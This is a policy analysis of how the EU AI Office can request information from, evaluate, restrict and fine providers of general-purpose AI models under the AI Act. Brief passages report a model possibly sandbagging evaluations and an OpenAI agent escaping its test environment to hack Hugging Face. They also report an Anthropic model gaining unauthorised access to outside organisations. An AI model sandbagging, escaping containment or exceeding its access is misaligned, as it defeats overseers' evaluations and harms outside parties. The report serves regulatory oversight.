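The AI Office had not announced any fines or formal proceedings under the AI Act by early December. Uuk reports that in November it was still collecting information, including further details from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Officials may be working through the replies or sending second requests to companies that ignored the first. The office can do either without announcing it, so the lack of announcements in the autumn is weak evidence that it has lost interest.

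### How requests worked under the Digital Services Act

Christoph wondered whether the AI Office would use requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission used them routinely from the start. In January 2024, it sent requests to 17 large platforms and search engines at once, from Facebook to the fashion retailer Zalando, mainly about researchers' access to data. Cyprus Mail's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) lists them all. By the end of that year, the Commission had opened formal proceedings over TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram. Most of the others, including Booking.com and Pinterest, had answered some questions, and the Commission had taken no further public action on them.

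IAPP's *European Commission requests information from multiple VLOPs, VLOSEs under DSA* (2024) reported that the Commission asked eight services about the risks of generative AI in March 2024. At the same time, the Commission opened its case against AliExpress and sent LinkedIn a request about advertising based on sensitive personal data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission described the requests as investigatory acts that did not prejudge further steps. LinkedIn switched off the advertising feature that June without the Commission opening proceedings.

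The LinkedIn case is probably the best argument for routine requests. A company that has to explain a practice in writing, and can be fined for misleading answers, may decide it is easier to stop the practice. Similarly, a developer that had to tell the AI Office how little access it gave external evaluators might give them more access before its next release.

Requests can also be the beginning of something more serious, as X found out.

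| Step | X, under the Digital Services Act | Providers of general-purpose models, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2023 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | None announced by early December 2026 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None announced |
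| First fine | 5 December 2025 (€120 million) | None announced |

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X 67 days after its first request for information and fined the company almost 26 months after that request. X was the first company the Commission fined under that Act, so other cases took even longer. At the pace of the X case, the Commission would have opened its first case under the AI Act by 30 October 2026, which it did not do, and would impose a fine in October 2028.

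Under the Implementing Regulation, the AI Office can use the Commission's other powers over providers before formal proceedings are opened. If a provider's answer is unsatisfactory, the Office could therefore move straight to evaluating the model. Speed matters because developers replace their leading models so quickly that a fine in 2028 would probably concern a model that few people still used.

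The fine against X covered a misleading system of blue ticks, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data, all of which outsiders could see. The nearest equivalent under the AI Act is a missing summary of training data. Officials can check for that in a few minutes, but they can judge a company's protection against model theft only from evidence the company supplies. The copyright requests may therefore lead to a fine before the safety requests do.

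## Evaluating a model: legal access and the capacity to use it

Officials who doubt a provider's written answers about its model eventually have to examine the model itself. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission do this without the provider's agreement. The provider does not have to stop selling the model or postpone a launch during the evaluation.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

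The Commission can evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but only after finding the information it gathered under Article 91 insufficient. To investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate only models classed as having systemic risk, but it does not need to request information first.

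Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot break into a well-defended network. If officials doubt the tests behind that claim, they have to ask for the results before they can evaluate the model for compliance. But if they learn that criminals are using the model for such attacks, they can evaluate it immediately, even if the provider's paperwork is complete.

In both cases the AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each member state has one representative. The Board can advise against an evaluation but cannot veto it.

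The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*. The Implementing Regulation treats this request as a formal Commission decision, so a provider knows it can't safely ignore it, though it might be unsure about a "simple" request for information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told reporters that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own", according to Stan.

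A provider can challenge a Commission decision on access in the EU courts, but doing so does not normally suspend the decision. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained in March 2026 that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The adopted rules on evaluations do not add a way to do this.

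### Warnings from the Scientific Panel

Article 92 specifically mentions a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel as a reason to investigate systemic risk. *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* explains that the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second kind of alert would more naturally lead to designating the model than to evaluating it.

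*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which is 31 of the current 60, however many vote. A member who does not reply therefore counts against the alert, unless the panel's own rules treat silence as consent, which the regulation allows. Asking the European Commission to send a provider a request for information requires only a third of the members, or 20.

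Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it or close it. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks start, and it must inform the Board before taking any measure. The panel cannot force the Commission to evaluate a model, even if its members are unanimous.

Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. But the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they would apparently do this work unpaid. That is a lot to expect of academics, who would be building a case about a company that has far more information than they do.

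The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the most the regulation allows, who serve renewable two-year terms. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter, are also members. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

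According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. No qualified alert had become public by early December. The panel may still have issued one, since the regulation does not require its secretariat to publish alerts.

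### How deep the access goes

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 specifies those means. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

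Article 2 of the regulation requires the Commission's decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. The decision can also set minimum standards for performance, response time and the volume of queries the provider must handle. Without such standards, a provider could grant access but respond too slowly for anyone to run a large test.

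The regulation lists several levels of access, and each would let evaluators do something different.

| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model many prompts and score its answers |
| Source code | See how the provider runs the model and what filters surround it |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal activity, or retrain it to find abilities it hides or refuses to use |
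| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the computers that run the model and how the provider protects them |
| System state | Pause the model during a task and change what it is working with |
| Everything the provider's employees can use | Test internal versions with the provider's own tools |

The case for going beyond APIs is strongest for models that may behave differently when tested. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging". This means that the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Testers who see only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or didn't try. If they have the weights, they can train the model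 briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply.

The regulation limits all access to what is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Officials checking a provider's copyright policy would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights. If they were investigating loss of control, they could probably justify demanding almost everything in the table.

Uuk also asked for a guarantee that evaluators could test both the version of the model on sale and a version without its safeguards. The adopted text does not mention this, but a provider whose own staff use a version without safeguards would presumably have to share it. He wanted the length of an evaluation to match the model's complexity and risk, and he wanted the Commission to publish a summary of its findings. The adopted rules on evaluations require neither, and without a published summary the public may never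 learn that an evaluation took place or what the results were.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable logs that would record how officials use the model, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. For example, it could train the model overnight on answers to the questions it had seen.

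CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs to detect intruders and that Article 55 itself requires them to protect systemic-risk models. It suggested running the tests in a controlled environment that keeps the logs. The worry is reasonable, because a thief could use an account that reaches the weights without leaving a trace to steal a model undetected. In August the AI Office asked providers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model.

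The phrase about necessity allows for a compromise. For example, a provider could record when the Commission's account was active and how much data left the premises, but not what officials typed.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can evaluate a model using its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It normally finds experts through a public call for expressions of interest, and can keep a standing list of them to avoid running a new call each time. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buy evaluations under the EU's procurement rules.

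When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Experts must declare their interests. The regulation only requires the Commission to take these ties into account, so a recent contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert.

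Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk writes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. He nonetheless proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. After that, he would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from the previous 12 months. He also wanted to bar evaluators from joining a provider for a year after their appointment, so that they would not write favourable reports in the hope of a job. The adopted text does not include this bar.

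The shortage makes it harder for the Commission to require strict independence. Outside organisations mostly learn to test the leading models by working with the companies that make them, so the most experienced people are also likely to have ties to those companies that could compromise their independence.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. A provider can raise concerns about an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

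### What CCIA Europe's objections changed

In April, CCIA Europe complained about the March 2026 draft, which PPC Land quotes at length. The Commission accepted several of the association's procedural complaints but very little of what it wanted on access.

| CCIA Europe's position | March 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Access should be limited, with APIs as the preferred method | Many levels of access, up to that of employees | The same levels, "not limited to" that of employees, but appropriate to the evaluation's aims |
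| Access to the model should be a last resort | No such rule | No such rule |
| Providers should keep their logs | Commission can have them "disable and remove" logging | Commission can have them disable logging |
| Providers should be able to object to an expert | No formal procedure | Providers can submit reasoned observations |
| One expert should not evaluate several competitors | No rule against it | Commission must consider earlier appointments |
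| Members of the Scientific Panel should not carry out evaluations | Direct appointment allowed | Direct appointment allowed |
| Providers need at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Commission should reopen closed cases only on significant new evidence | Reopening possible "at any time" | "At any time" gone, but no closed list of reasons |

The final wording on access is arguably worse for providers than the draft. CCIA Europe had complained that the list of access levels seemed open-ended, and the adopted text makes this explicit. The requirement that access suit the evaluation's aims helps providers and is close to what AI & Partners had asked for, but the Commission decides in the first instance what access is appropriate.

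CCIA Europe's argument for making access a last resort was stronger for compliance evaluations than for systemic-risk evaluations. Article 92 already requires the Commission to try requesting information before it evaluates compliance. The legislators left that step out for systemic risk, and an implementing regulation could hardly add it.

The association's concern about panel members is more serious, since the same person could vote for an alert about a model and then test that model. The 2025 regulation on the panel partly addresses this. If appointing a member as an evaluator could compromise a task they already have on the panel, the Commission must give that task to someone else. But the regulation does not expressly stop a member who voted for an alert from testing the model afterwards.

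These rules support the premise that the Commission can examine a model about as closely as the people who built it, which is one part of the argument that the regime amounts to approval in practice. Commenting on the draft in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS advised that the breadth of access "underscores the importance of early engagement". A provider that engages early still doesn't need anyone's consent to launch.

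### The claim about evaluation before release

Article 92 does not require a provider to submit each new model or to wait for the results of an evaluation. It refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention release. When the enforcement powers began, Stan reported that the Commission could "demand to evaluate models before regional release", which is wrong if it means routine review before launch.

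The Commission may still be able to evaluate some versions before people in the EU can use them. The clearest case is an upgrade to a model already on the EU market. An upgrade from the same training run counts as the same model, so the Commission could presumably request access to it while the provider is still preparing it.

It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate a wholly new model before it is placed on the market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before that point, and lawyers disagree about how far this limits the Commission's powers.

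Even if the law allows an early evaluation, there may not be time for one. The provider in the earlier example finishes training on 6 May and releases its model eight weeks later, on 1 July. In that time, the AI Office would have to consult the Board, adopt a decision and wait for the provider to set up access. If it then followed the Code of Practice's guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations, the testing alone would take four weeks. For a compliance evaluation, the Office would first have to request information and receive an unsatisfactory answer, which could easily use up the eight weeks.

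If officials started investigating systemic risk in May, they could finish by the end of June, but with little time to spare. The provider could still launch on 1 July regardless of what the testers found, unless the Commission had also ordered interim measures.

### How many people can do the work

Reports put the AI Office's staff at between 36 and 140, mostly because they count different groups. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before enforcement began. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office includes units for robotics and innovation, whose staff have little to do with supervising models.

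*Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published by The Next Web at the end of July, gives the figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is almost certainly the same safety unit. A few people may have left since Virkkunen's answer, or she may have included support staff or contractors.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a third figure of 71 staff across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. If 36 of them work on safety, the other 35 work on compliance. The figures are reasonably consistent with each other. About half of the AI Office enforces the rules, and about a quarter could judge whether a model is dangerous.

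The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people at the end of that year, 49 short of the 160 that Pour Demain wants by 2030. The gap is wider than that because the compliance unit also works on parts of the Act unrelated to general-purpose models.

If the safety unit divided its 36 people evenly among the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess, nine would work on each. The same people would also have to read Model Reports, follow up on the August requests and look into the summer's incidents. Five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, wrote to the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks.

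The AI Office has been slow to fill senior posts but has done better at hiring specialists. In 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, a role that involves evaluating general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in 2024, and the safety unit attracted Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute.

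By the end of July, about nineteen months after applications closed, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. In November the Commission still listed him as a member of the Scientific Panel. Either the list is out of date or he now advises the AI Office while sitting on the panel whose warnings the Office must assess.

The AI Office can make up for some of the shortage by using outsiders. According to The Next Web, it already works with external evaluators, who had trouble getting access to some leading models earlier in 2026. Contractors can provide expertise that the office needs only occasionally, such as knowledge of biological weapons. But officials still have to choose the tests, check the results and defend them against a company's lawyers.

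### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Hungary's similar proposal would place EU safety teams, rather than independent experts, inside the leading companies.

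An evaluator based at the company might learn things that a four-week test of a finished model would miss. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that the EU had "learned of it from a corporate blog". An evaluator reading OpenAI's internal incident records could have raised the matter sooner.

In its questions for the workshop, the AI Office asks whether evaluators should see models that companies use only internally and get advance notice of new training methods, who should grade the evaluators, and when a company could delay publication of the evaluators' findings. Martino Lena considers this kind of access necessary but only a first step, because companies would still not have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing.

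The AI Office could still evaluate a model today, starting with the standard tests that many researchers run through an API every week. The uncertainty is mostly about deeper forms of access, where a mistake could expose a company's secrets and few people outside the companies have much practice.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The best-known attempt by EU officials to examine a leading model took place before Article 92 was enforceable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could outperform most humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before other models matched its abilities.

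No EU authority had access to the model, but heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could test it and found that an early version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee that the office had talked to Anthropic but still could not use Mythos, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with the Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, "if needed", once its powers began in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cyber model, which helped it look more cooperative than Anthropic.

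Thirty members of the European Parliament also wrote to Virkkunen that month, calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access. At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported on 1 June.

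After the offer, the two sides still had to agree on "secure access", as a source told Agence Europe, and the EU had to set up its own safeguards before ENISA could use the model. They also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report relayed by heise online. A government agency that tests a model on the company's servers may reveal which of its own weaknesses it is worried about.

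A US government order may have added to the delay. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the government ordered Mythos and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with more safeguards, to be taken offline worldwide in June, citing a claimed way to bypass the safeguards.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only a week earlier, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had gained access to Mythos five months after Anthropic's announcement and more than three months after its offer of access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1.

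Article 92 of the AI Act gives the right of access to models to the Commission, not to ENISA. The Next Web described the outcome as one of the first examples of the Act working as intended, but mistakenly credited Article 55, which sets out providers' duties, with giving regulators the right to examine models. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers made any difference.

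Article 92 would have been an awkward basis for access in any case. The Commission can use it to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but ENISA also wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in European systems before attackers did, which Article 92 does not obviously cover. The EU may therefore still depend on companies' goodwill when it wants a model for defence, even though it can now demand access for supervision.

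Anthropic chose who could use Mythos and when, and for months it did not include any EU body. The episode therefore gives little support to the idea that companies already need the Commission's approval. Because it happened before August, the Commission also could not threaten a fine. A refusal today would be a better test of how effective the Commission's power is.

### Formal evaluations so far

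The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. Mätzler's 2 December review of the start of enforcement was about requests for information. ENISA's tests were not Article 92 evaluations, because the companies agreed to them outside the formal procedure. The Commission could have begun an evaluation privately, since it does not have to announce one, but no company or official has mentioned one.

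OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the most likely candidates for an evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office's requests to them concern an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Before those requests, officials had only documents that the companies had volunteered. A compliance evaluation has to follow a formal request, so gaps in those documents would not have been enough to justify one. Inadequate answers to the formal requests would be enough. An evaluation to investigate systemic risk does not require a prior formal request, so the Commission chose to keep asking questions through November when it did not have to.

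## Requiring mitigations, restricting a model and imposing fines

If officials find a problem when they evaluate a model, the Commission can use Article 93 of the Act to ask the provider to add safeguards or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the provider under Article 101.

### What the Commission can request

The Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

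| Measure | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Publish a missing summary of training data |
| Mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Check the identity of customers who use the model for hacking |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | Stop offering the model in the EU |

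The power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the heaviest duties. If a provider kept its model weights on poorly protected servers, it would breach Article 55, but the Commission could not simply tell it to comply, as it could over a missing summary. The Commission would have to fine the provider, or evaluate the model and show that the weak security raises serious concern about a systemic risk. A late incident report is even harder to address through Article 93, because no mitigation can make it arrive on time, so a fine is the obvious remedy.

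The omission may be an oversight, or lawmakers may have thought that mitigation measures covered most of what Article 55 requires. Recital 164 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" and doesn't exclude any. A court could use the recital to read Article 93 broadly, but a recital cannot add a power that the article does not contain.

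Oddly, the most drastic measures also have the fewest conditions. Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking for an extra safeguard, but not before asking the provider to withdraw it. EU law requires these decisions to be proportionate, so a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough. The recital also describes market restrictions as a way to enforce obligations, which suggests that the Commission should at least suspect a breach. A provider that had to withdraw a model the Commission had not evaluated would therefore have good arguments in court, but it might already have lost the EU market by then.

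### What restriction, withdrawal and recall can achieve

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page cover the withdrawal and recall of AI systems but not of models, so officials would have to adapt them. Withdrawal means preventing a system already in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall also affects existing users, because it means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The page does not define restriction, but it defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. A restriction could therefore limit who can get the model or, as KIberblick suggests, leave EU customers without certain versions or functions.

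How well these orders work depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Order | Model on the provider's own servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider limits the model to certain customers or turns off some functions | The provider can limit its own service, but anyone with the weights can do without it |
| Withdrawal | The provider and its resellers stop supplying the model to new customers | The provider can delete its own download page and ask other sites to do the same |
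| Recall | The provider cuts off existing customers in the EU | The provider can ask people to delete their copies, but cannot make them |

BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that the provider of an open-licence model may host none of the copies in use, even if businesses in the EU are running thousands of them (BSA, 2026). BSA was objecting to the Commission's demands for access to hosting infrastructure, but the same fact limits what a recall can do. A recall order might still persuade law-abiding businesses to drop the model, but it would do little about criminals, who are often the reason for the order.

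The Commission can therefore reliably prevent the harm from a model with published weights only if it acts before publication. This is a strong argument for some check before release, at least for models whose weights the provider plans to publish. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, because the provider can turn the model off within hours.

Turning off such a model would also affect every business that had built a product on it. KIberblick advises project managers to list the model's availability in the EU as a separate risk, with a low probability but a high impact for products that rely on AI agents. It also advises developers to write their software so that they can switch models without rebuilding it.

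The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Unlike the articles on information and access, Article 93 does not expressly oblige the provider to comply, but artificialintelligenceact.eu derives that obligation from providers' general duty to cooperate under Article 53. The Commission cannot turn off a model itself, so it ultimately relies on the threat of a fine.

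### Dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the provider of a systemic-risk model may be able to settle the matter by offering binding commitments in a structured dialogue.

Commitments can benefit both the provider, which keeps its model on the market and chooses safeguards it knows it can build, and the Commission, which gets those safeguards without having to prove an infringement. The commitments have to address a systemic risk, so a provider cannot use them to settle a dispute about copyright. The Commission can also reject an offer it considers too weak.

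Christoph expects the first dialogues to influence how providers treat later ones. If the Commission accepts vague assurances, other companies will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation. A useful commitment would have to be specific enough for officials to check, such as a promise to start verifying every customer who runs automated hacking tasks by a set date.

If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen a fining case. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably still have to prove the underlying infringement. Under competition law, it can fine a company just for breaking a binding commitment.

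The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes another kind of conversation, the informal "technical compliance dialogue", as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. The page is the clearest official support for the view of the regime as supervision after notification, but it states a policy that the Commission could change without amending the Act.

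### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which governs how authorities deal with unsafe products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

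The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it. But it may need to give the provider only ten working days before asking it to withdraw its most valuable product, even though the withdrawal would cost many providers far more than the fine.

### Urgent interim measures

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. These can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. This is the closest the Commission comes to having a power of approval, and it is not in the Act itself.

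The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach, though the provider has not yet had a full chance to rebut it.

Suppose a provider releases a model without testing whether it can help people make biological weapons, and a week later researchers get it to produce working instructions for a toxin. The missing tests are evidence that the provider broke Article 55, and the researchers' result shows that the matter is urgent. The Commission could order the provider to take the model off the market that week, then investigate further.

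This still differs from approval, because the model stays on the market if officials do nothing. The Commission has to notice the problem, gather evidence, adopt a decision and defend it in court. It must also identify an infringement, so Article 5(3) does not apply if a provider has met all its duties and its model is dangerous anyway. That should be rare, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and officials could usually argue that the provider of a dangerous model has not mitigated them adequately.

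Once the Commission has made an order, the provider is in much the same position as a licence applicant, because it cannot sell its model until officials agree or a court intervenes. Article 5(3) sets no limit on how long an order can last and has no rule on what happens to it when the Commission opens formal proceedings.

The standard for making an order is lower than in competition law, where the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU* describes a recent competition case. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's decision to shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. It sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 and more in April, then ordered interim measures. Even this urgent procedure took at least four months. Article 5(3) requires only "serious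 damage" and no formal objections beforehand, so the Commission could act much faster against an AI provider if it had the evidence.

An order could come with almost no warning, which gives some support to the argument that the regime amounts to approval in practice. A provider about to spend heavily on a launch would like to know that officials have no objection. But because an order requires an infringement, the provider can also protect itself by testing the model thoroughly and keeping good records. Its Model Report would then be its best defence, whether or not the AI Office had commented on it.

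The Commission kept Article 5(3) despite opposition from industry, and without the changes the article's supporters wanted. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and guarantee a right to be heard. The adopted text includes neither safeguard, but the rights in Article 94 should still apply, even if only after the order in urgent cases.

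Uuk supported the power because a model's failures can spread quickly to the businesses and people that use it. He asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market, and to allow orders after proceedings have opened as well as before. The adopted text does neither explicitly. "Made available" should cover models already on sale, since the term includes every later supply of a model and not just the first. The limit on timing is harder to avoid through interpretation, and Uuk is right to call it arbitrary. If officials discovered an urgent danger a month after opening a case, they would apparently have to use Article 93 instead.

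### Does the Act allow interim measures?

The Commission probably could not give itself this power through an implementing regulation, which can only fill in the details of a law. The Implementing Regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis. Article 92(6) concerns arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6), as the European Commission reproduces it, concerns "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine.

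The Implementing Regulation's statement of its scope mentions only evaluations and fining proceedings. An interim order that keeps a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and it can't easily count as an arrangement for fining proceedings, because the Commission can make it only before those proceedings begin. The regulation's preamble does not explain why interim measures are needed.

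CCIA Europe argues on similar grounds that Article 5(3) is unlawful. In its view, the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. The Digital Services Act strengthens this argument, because lawmakers expressly gave the Commission power to order interim measures against online platforms there but wrote no equivalent into Chapter V or the enforcement rules for general-purpose models.

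The best reply is that Article 93 already allows the Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn, without any special condition. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets out when the Commission may use that existing power urgently, and adds conditions that protect the provider. Uuk roughly agrees, writing that the provision "clarifies" that the Commission may act swiftly. He bases this on the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before they have full proof of harm.

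This reply has two weaknesses. Article 93 refers to requesting measures, not ordering them, and the Act does not authorise an implementing regulation about Article 93. But the Commission would still have a good reason to rely on Article 93, because it can fine a provider for failing to comply with a measure requested under that article. No ground in Article 101 clearly covers disobeying an interim order, so an order that cited only Article 5(3) might be unenforceable.

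Not every industry group objected. BSA criticised several other parts of the draft in its response to the same consultation but did not mention interim measures. The question will probably stay open until the Commission makes an order and a provider challenges it. CCIA Europe seems to have the better argument on the wording of the Act, but a court might be reluctant to rule that the EU cannot act urgently against a dangerous model, especially when Article 93 allows nearly the same result by another route.

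### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If turnover is below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

*EU AI Act unpacked #11*, by the law firm Freshfields, interprets turnover as the whole corporate group's turnover. A small AI laboratory owned by a large technology company could therefore face a very large fine. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

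The date of the decision can greatly affect the maximum fine for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer's turnover is €2 billion in 2026 and €20 billion in 2027. If the preceding year is the one before the decision, as in competition law, the maximum fine for the same conduct would rise from €60 million in December 2027 to €600 million in January 2028.

There are four grounds for a fine:

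- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

Christoph reports a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer information requests or refuse access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds. The lower figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities and notified bodies, mainly about AI systems. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for refusing access would be €200 million under Christoph's figures, compared with €600 million under Article 101.

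The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice. Signing the Code of Practice could therefore reduce a fine, but a signatory that ignored its commitments would be unlikely to receive much leniency.

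### Whether a fine is enough to remove a model

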